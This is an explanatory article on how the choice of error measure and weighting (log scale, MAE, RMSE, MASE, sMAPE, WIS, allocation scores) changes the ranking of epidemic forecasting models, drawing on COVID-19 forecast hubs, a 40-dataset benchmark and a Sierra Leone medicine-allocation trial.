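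Bosse and colleagues tested how much the models' ranking depends on taking logarithms. They scored seven models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub with WIS, once on the original counts and once on the log scale. The forecasts covered cases and deaths in 32 locations over 92 weeks. They used pairwise comparisons to correct for missing forecasts.

For a single target, such as cases in one country in one week, the models mostly ranked in the same order on both scales. Two point forecasts can change order only if one is too high and the other too low, because otherwise the one closer to the true count is closer on either scale. With 1,000 true cases, a forecast of 600 is closer in cases than one of 1,500, with an error of 400 against 500. On the log scale, 1,500 is closer, because it is wrong by a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.67. Such reversals need fairly large misses, which may be why the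 two scales agreed less at longer horizons.

With quantile forecasts, a difference in spread can also reverse the ranking. Bosse and colleagues construct an example with a wide and a narrow forecast, both with a mean of 10. If the outcome is far above 10, the wide forecast scores better on raw case counts but worse on the log scale, because it also gave a high probability to counts near zero, which are far from the outcome in relative terms.

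Averaging over countries and weeks changed the models' relative performance considerably, again more so at longer horizons. The hub's ensemble nevertheless stayed first on both scales. In the two-week-ahead case forecasts, a model called ILM-EKF and the hub's baseline moved the most, in opposite directions:

- ILM-EKF did better on the log scale. Much of its score in cases came from forecasts that were too high, and the log scale penalises those less.
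- The baseline did worse on the log scale, because it often gave a substantial probability to zero cases.

The baseline's death forecasts seem to have done worse for the same reason. The other models' rankings also changed, but no single kind of error clearly explains why.

The researchers had first removed a few wildly wrong forecasts, less than 0.2% of any model's total, because these had too much influence on the averages. They say that an ordinary evaluation should normally keep such forecasts. If they had kept them here, the ranking in cases could have looked quite different, because a single enormous miss raises the average error far more in cases than in logarithms.

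### Fifteen models on 40 datasets

The benchmark mentioned at the start is *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026). It has 40 datasets covering eight diseases, and 21 of the datasets are about COVID-19. Each dataset contains 4 to 107 series, usually one for each region of a country. Two of the 15 models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, are foundation models, which are trained in advance on a huge collection of time series and then forecast a new series without further training. The researchers ranked the models from 1 to 15 on each dataset and averaged the ranks. The table gives these averages for seven models at the shortest horizon (7 days, 4 weeks or 6 months, depending on the data), with each model's overall place in brackets.

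| Model | RMSE | MAE | MASE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 2.80 (1st) | 2.54 (1st) | 2.04 (1st) | 4.12 (2nd) |
| TimesFM | 3.44 (2nd) | 3.44 (2nd) | 2.43 (2nd) | 2.75 (1st) |
| KAN, a neural network | 5.22 (3rd) | 5.27 (3rd) | 5.66 (3rd) | 5.00 (4th) |
| NHiTS, a neural network | 7.02 (4th) | 7.05 (4th) | 9.37 (11th) | 7.25 (6th) |
| Random forest, an average of decision trees | 8.07 (7th) | 8.39 (8th) | 6.04 (4th) | 4.88 (3rd) |
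| NBeats, a neural network | 8.76 (10th) | 8.67 (10th) | 11.83 (15th) | 10.57 (12th) |
| Naive | 11.98 (15th) | 12.37 (15th) | 10.29 (14th) | 10.05 (10th) |

Squaring the errors hardly changes the ranking here. Over all 15 models, the rank correlation between the RMSE and MAE orders is 0.99. Between MAE and MASE it is only 0.69. MASE is MAE divided by a fixed number for each series, so the two must rank the models identically on any one series. Their overall rankings differ because Panja and colleagues calculate each measure for every region and then average over the regions in a dataset. Regions with many cases dominate the average MAE, while regions with a quiet training period can dominate the average MASE.

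On Canadian COVID-19 data, the choice of measure reversed the ranking of two neural networks, NHiTS and the LSTM. NHiTS had an MAE of 101 cases a day, about a quarter of the LSTM's 397, but its MASE was 512, about 70 times the LSTM's 7.3. That MASE is an average over 16 series, so at least one series must have had a MASE of 512 or more, probably one from a place with almost no cases. The LSTM seems to have forecast close to zero everywhere, which was a serious error in the large provinces but made little difference where hardly anyone was ill.

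Zeros distort sMAPE in a different way, because any forecast above zero gets the maximum error of 200% when the true count is zero. In the data on Zika in Mexico, where 75% of the counts are zero, Chronos-2 had the lowest MAE of the 15 models, 0.12 cases a week, but the highest sMAPE, 197%. TimesFM had a slightly higher MAE of 0.14 but the lowest sMAPE, 103%. It may have often forecast exactly zero, with the calculation treating a zero forecast of a zero count as no error. Differences like this probably helped TimesFM overtake Chronos-2 under sMAPE.

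Panja and colleagues left out sMAPE for one Malaysian dengue dataset, and MASE for COVID-19 in Chile and Canada at the two longer horizons, because they considered these scores unstable. They attribute the instability to the many zeros in the test period. That explains the problem with sMAPE, but their MASE formula divides by a value calculated from the training period, so zeros there are the more likely cause of the problem with MASE. Because of these omissions, the average ranks for different measures don't cover exactly the same datasets.

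At the middle horizon (14 days, 8 weeks or 12 months), the choice of measure changes the winner. Chronos-2 is narrowly first under MASE, with an average rank of 2.45 against 2.51 for TimesFM, while TimesFM is first under RMSE, with 3.23 against 3.79. The MASE ranking omits Chile and Canada, but this doesn't explain the change, because omitting them from the RMSE ranking too would slightly increase TimesFM's lead. However, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two models under MASE, so the change could be due to chance. The gap between these two models and the rest is much larger than the gap between them.

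A few of the benchmark's figures need care:

- The Indian COVID-19 data appear to be running totals, although the paper describes all its datasets as new cases. One model, DeepAR, had an sMAPE of 199.98% there, so its forecasts were practically zero and its MAE of 1.1 million must be close to the average count per region. Over 31 regions that makes 34 million, which is about India's total since the start of the pandemic. Averaging ranks limits the damage to one dataset in 40, whereas an average RMSE over the datasets would have depended almost entirely on India.
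- The naive model may not be what its name suggests. The paper says that it repeats the last value, but for Belgium its MAE and RMSE are both 291 cases a day, while 13 of the other 14 models had an MAE below 12. Misses that large and that uniform would fit a forecast of the long-run average better. Its low rank is therefore weak evidence against repeating the last value.
- In the Australian COVID-19 data, the model called Transformer has an MAE of 258 and an RMSE of 176, which is impossible for the same errors. It comes last there on either figure.

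### The same winner by a different margin

*A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using the same equations for disease spread. The mechanistic model simulates the epidemic with chance included. The physics-informed neural network learns to reproduce solutions of the equations and then serves as a fast substitute for them. The researchers tested forecasts from both models, one to four weeks ahead, on two simulated epidemics and on weekly COVID-19 deaths in London's first wave. The table shows each error divided by that of a baseline that repeats the last value. The last column is the interval score of the 80% interval alone.

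| Test | Model | MAE | RMSE | WIS | 80% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, slower epidemic | Neural network | 0.227 | 0.283 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| | Mechanistic | 0.189 | 0.222 | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| Simulated, faster epidemic | Neural network | 0.127 | 0.162 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| | Mechanistic | 0.094 | 0.119 | 0.094 | 0.099 |
| London | Neural network | 2.53 | 2.93 | 2.63 | 2.73 |
| | Mechanistic | 3.58 | 4.95 | 3.88 | 4.14 |

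All four measures rank the models in the same order in each test. The mechanistic model was more accurate on both simulated epidemics. In London, the neural network was more accurate than the mechanistic model, but the baseline was more accurate than both. Each test uses only one series, so differences in how the measures weight places cannot affect the ranking.

The choice of measure does change the margin. In London, the neural network's error was 29% lower than the mechanistic model's by MAE and 41% lower by RMSE. The larger gap under RMSE suggests that the mechanistic model made some very large errors. Both models greatly overestimated deaths as the wave grew and peaked, by a factor of about four to seven at the longer horizons, and the mechanistic model's forecasts were higher.

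At individual forecast horizons, the two models were sometimes so close that the winner depended on the measure. One week ahead in London, the mechanistic model had a 4% lower MAE, but the neural network was better by 9% to 19% on the other three measures. Four weeks ahead in the slower simulated epidemic, the mechanistic model had the lower MAE, but the neural network had a slightly lower WIS.

Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a prediction interval, gives a different winner in London. The mechanistic model's 90% intervals contained 44% of the outcomes and the neural network's contained 39%, so the less accurate model came slightly closer to the 90% target. Coverage alone is a poor way to choose a model, because a forecaster can raise it by widening every interval. On both simulated epidemics, the mechanistic model's 90% intervals contained every outcome, so they were wider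 than necessary. But when Rama and colleagues fitted both models to only the last five weeks of London data, without giving recent weeks extra weight, the neural network had better coverage as well as smaller errors.

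## When is absolute error the right measure?

Absolute error is the right measure when every missed case has about the same consequences wherever it occurs, as when one agency supplies medicine to several countries. It also works for comparing models within a single country, where differences in country size don't affect the comparison. It is a poor choice for testing whether a method works in many settings, or for rewarding early warnings while case numbers are still low.

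### When every missing treatment costs the same

Suppose an agency buys one treatment for each forecast case in two countries. One country will have 1,000 cases and the other a million. If both forecasts are 10% too low, 100 people go without treatment in the first country and 100,000 in the second, even though the percentage error is the same.

Bracher and colleagues defend absolute error by arguing, for example, that a forecast of 200 deaths when 400 people die should receive a larger penalty than a forecast of 2 when 4 die.

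The agency's costs show which measure of absolute error fits. Let $C$ be the price of a treatment and $L$ the loss, in the same currency, when a patient goes without one, with $L$ greater than $C$. If the agency buys $x$ treatments and $y$ people need one, the forecast error costs it

$$C(x-y) \;\text{ if it bought too many,} \qquad (L-C)(y-x) \;\text{ if it bought too few.}$$

When $L = 2C$, both expressions equal $C|x-y|$, so mean absolute error (MAE) multiplied by the price equals the average cost of the errors. For other values, the agency should buy the forecast quantile at level $1 - C/L$, as Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*. If the loss from a missing treatment is 20 times the price, the agency should buy the 95% quantile, and buying the median would leave it short far too often. The weighted interval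 score (WIS) amounts to an average over many such combinations of price and loss.

This argument doesn't support pooling squared errors across countries. The shortage of 100,000 treatments affects 1,000 times as many people as the shortage of 100, but its squared error is a million times as large. Squaring makes sense if the harm grows faster than the shortage, as when a hospital can absorb ten unexpected patients but not a hundred. Even then, the harm depends on hospital capacity, and a hundred extra patients could overwhelm a small country's hospitals while hardly affecting a large country's.

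The argument for absolute error is also about people who need care, but the data include only reported cases. Absolute error therefore gives less weight to a country that detects few of its infections, even if as many people are ill there as in other countries.

### What gives each person equal weight?

Bolin and Wallin's example of Poisson disease counts in counties raises a related question about people rather than treatments. If one county has 10,000 inhabitants and another has a million, with one expected case per 1,000 people in each, the expected counts are 10 and 1,000, with standard deviations of about 3.2 and 32.

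Suppose both forecasts are off by a tenth of a standard deviation. The table shows how much this mistake adds to the expected score in the large county, compared with the small one. The last column divides by population.

| Measure | Large county's weight relative to the small one's | Weight of a person in the small county relative to one in the large county |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 100 | 1 |
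| MAE | 10 | 10 |
| Locally scale invariant score | 1 | 100 |

A locally scale invariant score gives the two counties equal weight, so each inhabitant of the small county counts 100 times as much as an inhabitant of the large one. Mean squared error gives each person the same weight, which seems to contradict the supply example.

The difference arises because the Poisson distribution understates the uncertainty in large epidemics. If errors grew as they did in the European forecasts, the large county's weight would be about 57 under MAE and over 3,200 under mean squared error. MAE therefore comes much closer to giving each case equal weight.

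### Reasons to give small epidemics more weight

Bosse and colleagues set out the opposing case that each place should have a similar effect on the result if forecasts from different places provide similar amounts of information about a forecaster's ability. Someone who wants to know whether a method works in varied settings can learn as much from Taiwan as from the United States.

Weighting by cases wastes much of this information. Suppose one of 50 countries has half of all cases and the other 49 share the rest equally. If the countries' relative errors are independent and equally variable, an average weighted by cases is about as reliable as an equally weighted average over four countries. In general, the equivalent number of countries is $1/\sum w_c^2$, where $w_c$ is the weight of country $c$ and the weights add up to 1.

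Bosse and colleagues also argue that decision-makers may care especially about rises from low numbers. Suppose weekly cases start at 100 and double every week. A forecaster who expects no change is too low by 300 cases after two weeks. The same mistake starting from 10,000 weekly cases gives an error of 30,000, so absolute error penalises it 100 times as much. But the first epidemic reaches 6,400 cases a week after six weeks, and an early warning might have prevented many of them. Absolute error measures the shortfall in treatments that week but doesn't account for the infections a correct forecast could have helped to prevent.

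Equal weighting gives a chance fluctuation in a tiny epidemic as much influence as a serious error in a large one, and most small rises in cases may never become waves.

### Explicit weights for two countries

Every average over countries gives them weights, even if nobody chose them deliberately. One can make these weights visible by writing the average as

$$\text{average error} = \sum_c w_c \, \frac{\text{MAE}_c}{\bar{y}_c}, \qquad \sum_c w_c = 1,$$

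where $\bar{y}_c$ is the average number of cases in country $c$. Averaging the MAEs themselves ranks models in the same way as setting $w_c$ in proportion to $\bar{y}_c$.

Suppose the country with 1,000 cases has 5 million people and the one with a million cases has 50 million. Model A has an error of 10% in the large country and 40% in the small one. Model B has an error of 12% in the large country and 10% in the small one.

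| Weighting | Small country's weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per case | 0.1% | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Average of errors per 100,000 people | 1.0% | 10.3% | 12.0% |
| Equal weight per person | 9.1% | 12.7% | 11.8% |
| Equal weight per country | 50% | 25.0% | 11.0% |

Model A wins if the small country's weight is below 6.25%, and model B wins if it is higher. Reporting this threshold would let readers choose a model without accepting the evaluator's weights.

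Averaging errors per 100,000 people, as in the second row, weights each country's relative error by its cases per person, which are 100 times as high in the large country. It therefore doesn't give each person equal weight. For each person to count equally in an average of relative errors, the evaluator has to weight those errors by population.

Bosse and colleagues suggest another way to make such choices explicit, which is to add up scores from different scales with stated weights. For instance, an agency could divide errors in case counts and errors on a logarithmic scale by a fixed typical value for each, so that the larger numbers don't dominate, and then weight the two equally. Bosse and colleagues recommend asking decision-makers about their priorities before setting the weights.

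### Choosing a model for one country

The agency in the example can use a different model in each country. If all the forecasts are too low, using model A in both countries leaves 100,400 people without treatment, and using model B in both leaves 120,100. Using model A in the large country and model B in the small one reduces the total to 100,100.

Within a single country, all models forecast the same epidemic, so evaluators can compare their RMSEs or MAEs directly, provided the forecasts cover the same dates and horizons. Errors near the peak still dominate both measures. This suits a health service planning how many beds it will need at the peak, but not one that wants to know when the next wave is starting.

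A ranking based on one country also rests on less evidence. If that country has only a few weeks of past forecasts, a model's results in similar countries may be a better guide than a small lead over other models in that country.

Comparing two countries' RMSEs shows where forecasts missed by more cases, and so where a planner may need a larger reserve, but not which country had the better forecasts.

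### Scoring forecasts by unmet need

When several places share one limited supply, a planner can't consider each separately, because sending more to one leaves less for the others. Gerding and colleagues designed the allocation score for this situation. It measures how many people would go without if a planner divided the supply according to the forecasts.

The planner has $K$ units to divide and a forecast distribution of need for each place. The best division, according to the forecasts, minimises the expected number of people who go without. If every place receives something, this division gives them all the same forecast probability of running short. If one place had a higher probability than another, moving a unit to it from the other would reduce the expected shortage.

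Once the actual needs $y_i$ are known, the score compares the resulting shortage with the smallest one possible. If place $i$ received $x_i$ units, the score is

$$\sum_i \max(0,\, y_i - x_i) \;-\; \max\Bigl(0,\, \sum_i y_i - K\Bigr).$$

The second term is the shortage that would remain even with perfect foresight. Zero is the best possible score.

In Gerding and colleagues' example, the forecasts for two places are exponential distributions with means of 1 and 4, so the best division is always one to four. With 10 units, the places receive 2 and 8. If they turn out to need 1 and 10, the second place is short by 2. A perfect forecast would still have left a shortage of 1, so the score, which counts only the avoidable shortage, is 1. With 5 units and the same needs, the places receive 1 and 4, and the score is 0 because the whole shortage of 6 is unavoidable.

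The allocation score is in units of unmet need, like an absolute error, but it depends on whether the forecasts get the relative needs of different places right. If both forecast means were twice as large, the division of resources and the score would stay the same, so forecasts that are far too high or too low everywhere can still lead to a good division.

Gerding and colleagues applied the score to two-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 50 US states and Washington, DC, during the Omicron wave of 2021–22. They assumed that 15,000 units were available each day and that each admission needed one. The table shows six of the results for 3 January 2022, when there were 19,581 admissions, and the averages over 13 weeks. Lower values are better throughout.

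| Forecast | Allocation score, 3 January | Mean WIS, 3 January | Allocation score, 13 weeks | Mean WIS, 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 133 | 502 | 81 |
| Division by population, no forecast | 865 | – | 464 | – |
| Hub ensemble | 873 | 159 | 389 | 70 |
| USC's SIKJalpha | 995 | 91 | 1,473 | 155 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 | 643 | 112 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 129 | 526 | 67 |

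On 3 January, Bucky had the second-best WIS of ten models but the third-worst allocation score. Its forecasts were closer to the actual counts in many states, but allocating by them would have sent too much of the resource to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, which WIS penalised, but they captured the differences between states better. Following Bucky instead of CU-select would have left 689 more patients without the resource, equivalent to 4.6% of the supply.

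The two measures agreed much better over the whole period. Their rank correlation was 0.83 across the nine models with forecasts for all 13 weeks, compared with about 0.33 across the ten models on 3 January. Only the ensemble did better on average than dividing the supply by population, which uses no forecast. WIS cannot be used for this comparison because dividing by population gives it no forecast to score.

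The results depend partly on the assumed supply. When supply is far below or far above need, almost any sensible division scores well, so the weeks when admissions were close to 15,000 dominate the average. For 3 January, Gerding and colleagues also averaged the score over supplies from 200 to 60,000 units. With this averaging, SIKJalpha fell from third to seventh among the ten models, while CU-select stayed first. The teams had not designed their forecasts for this score, and a real resource such as ventilators would not match admissions one to one.

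The method also doesn't apply to vaccines and other resources that prevent infections, because how they are divided changes how many people fall ill. And it ignores fairness. In the example with 5 units, giving all of them to the second place would leave the same total shortage of 6. Planners can account for fairness by assigning a higher loss to unmet need in vulnerable places. If the loss is twice as high in one place, the best division makes that place half as likely to run short as the others.

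### Sharing out medicines in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone's government has used a similar objective to distribute routine medicines. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forecasts demand at each health facility and divides the available stock to minimise total unmet demand in units. The system supports a programme of free care for pregnant women and young children. In 2023, the government introduced it in five of 16 districts, selected at random. Consumption of the medicines in those five districts rose by an estimated 19% (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 34%, calculated from the published standard error).

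The system replaced a spreadsheet that used three-month averages, so the trial doesn't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of better forecasts. But Chung and colleagues explain why they did not minimise the number of facilities that run out, which would give every facility equal weight. Suppose a hospital needs 1,000 units, ten clinics need 100 each, and only 1,000 units are available. Minimising the number of facilities that run out would mean supplying all ten clinics and giving the hospital nothing, because only one facility would then be short.

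Minimising total unmet demand would not tell the planner how to divide the stock in this example either, because 1,000 units of demand go unmet under any division that wastes none. In practice, demand is uncertain, and equalising the risk of running short usually gives every facility a share. In the trial, consumption rose by 36% at larger facilities, with no statistically significant change at smaller ones. The government wanted to prioritise larger facilities, but a government that wanted to prioritise remote clinics would need to give their patients more weight.
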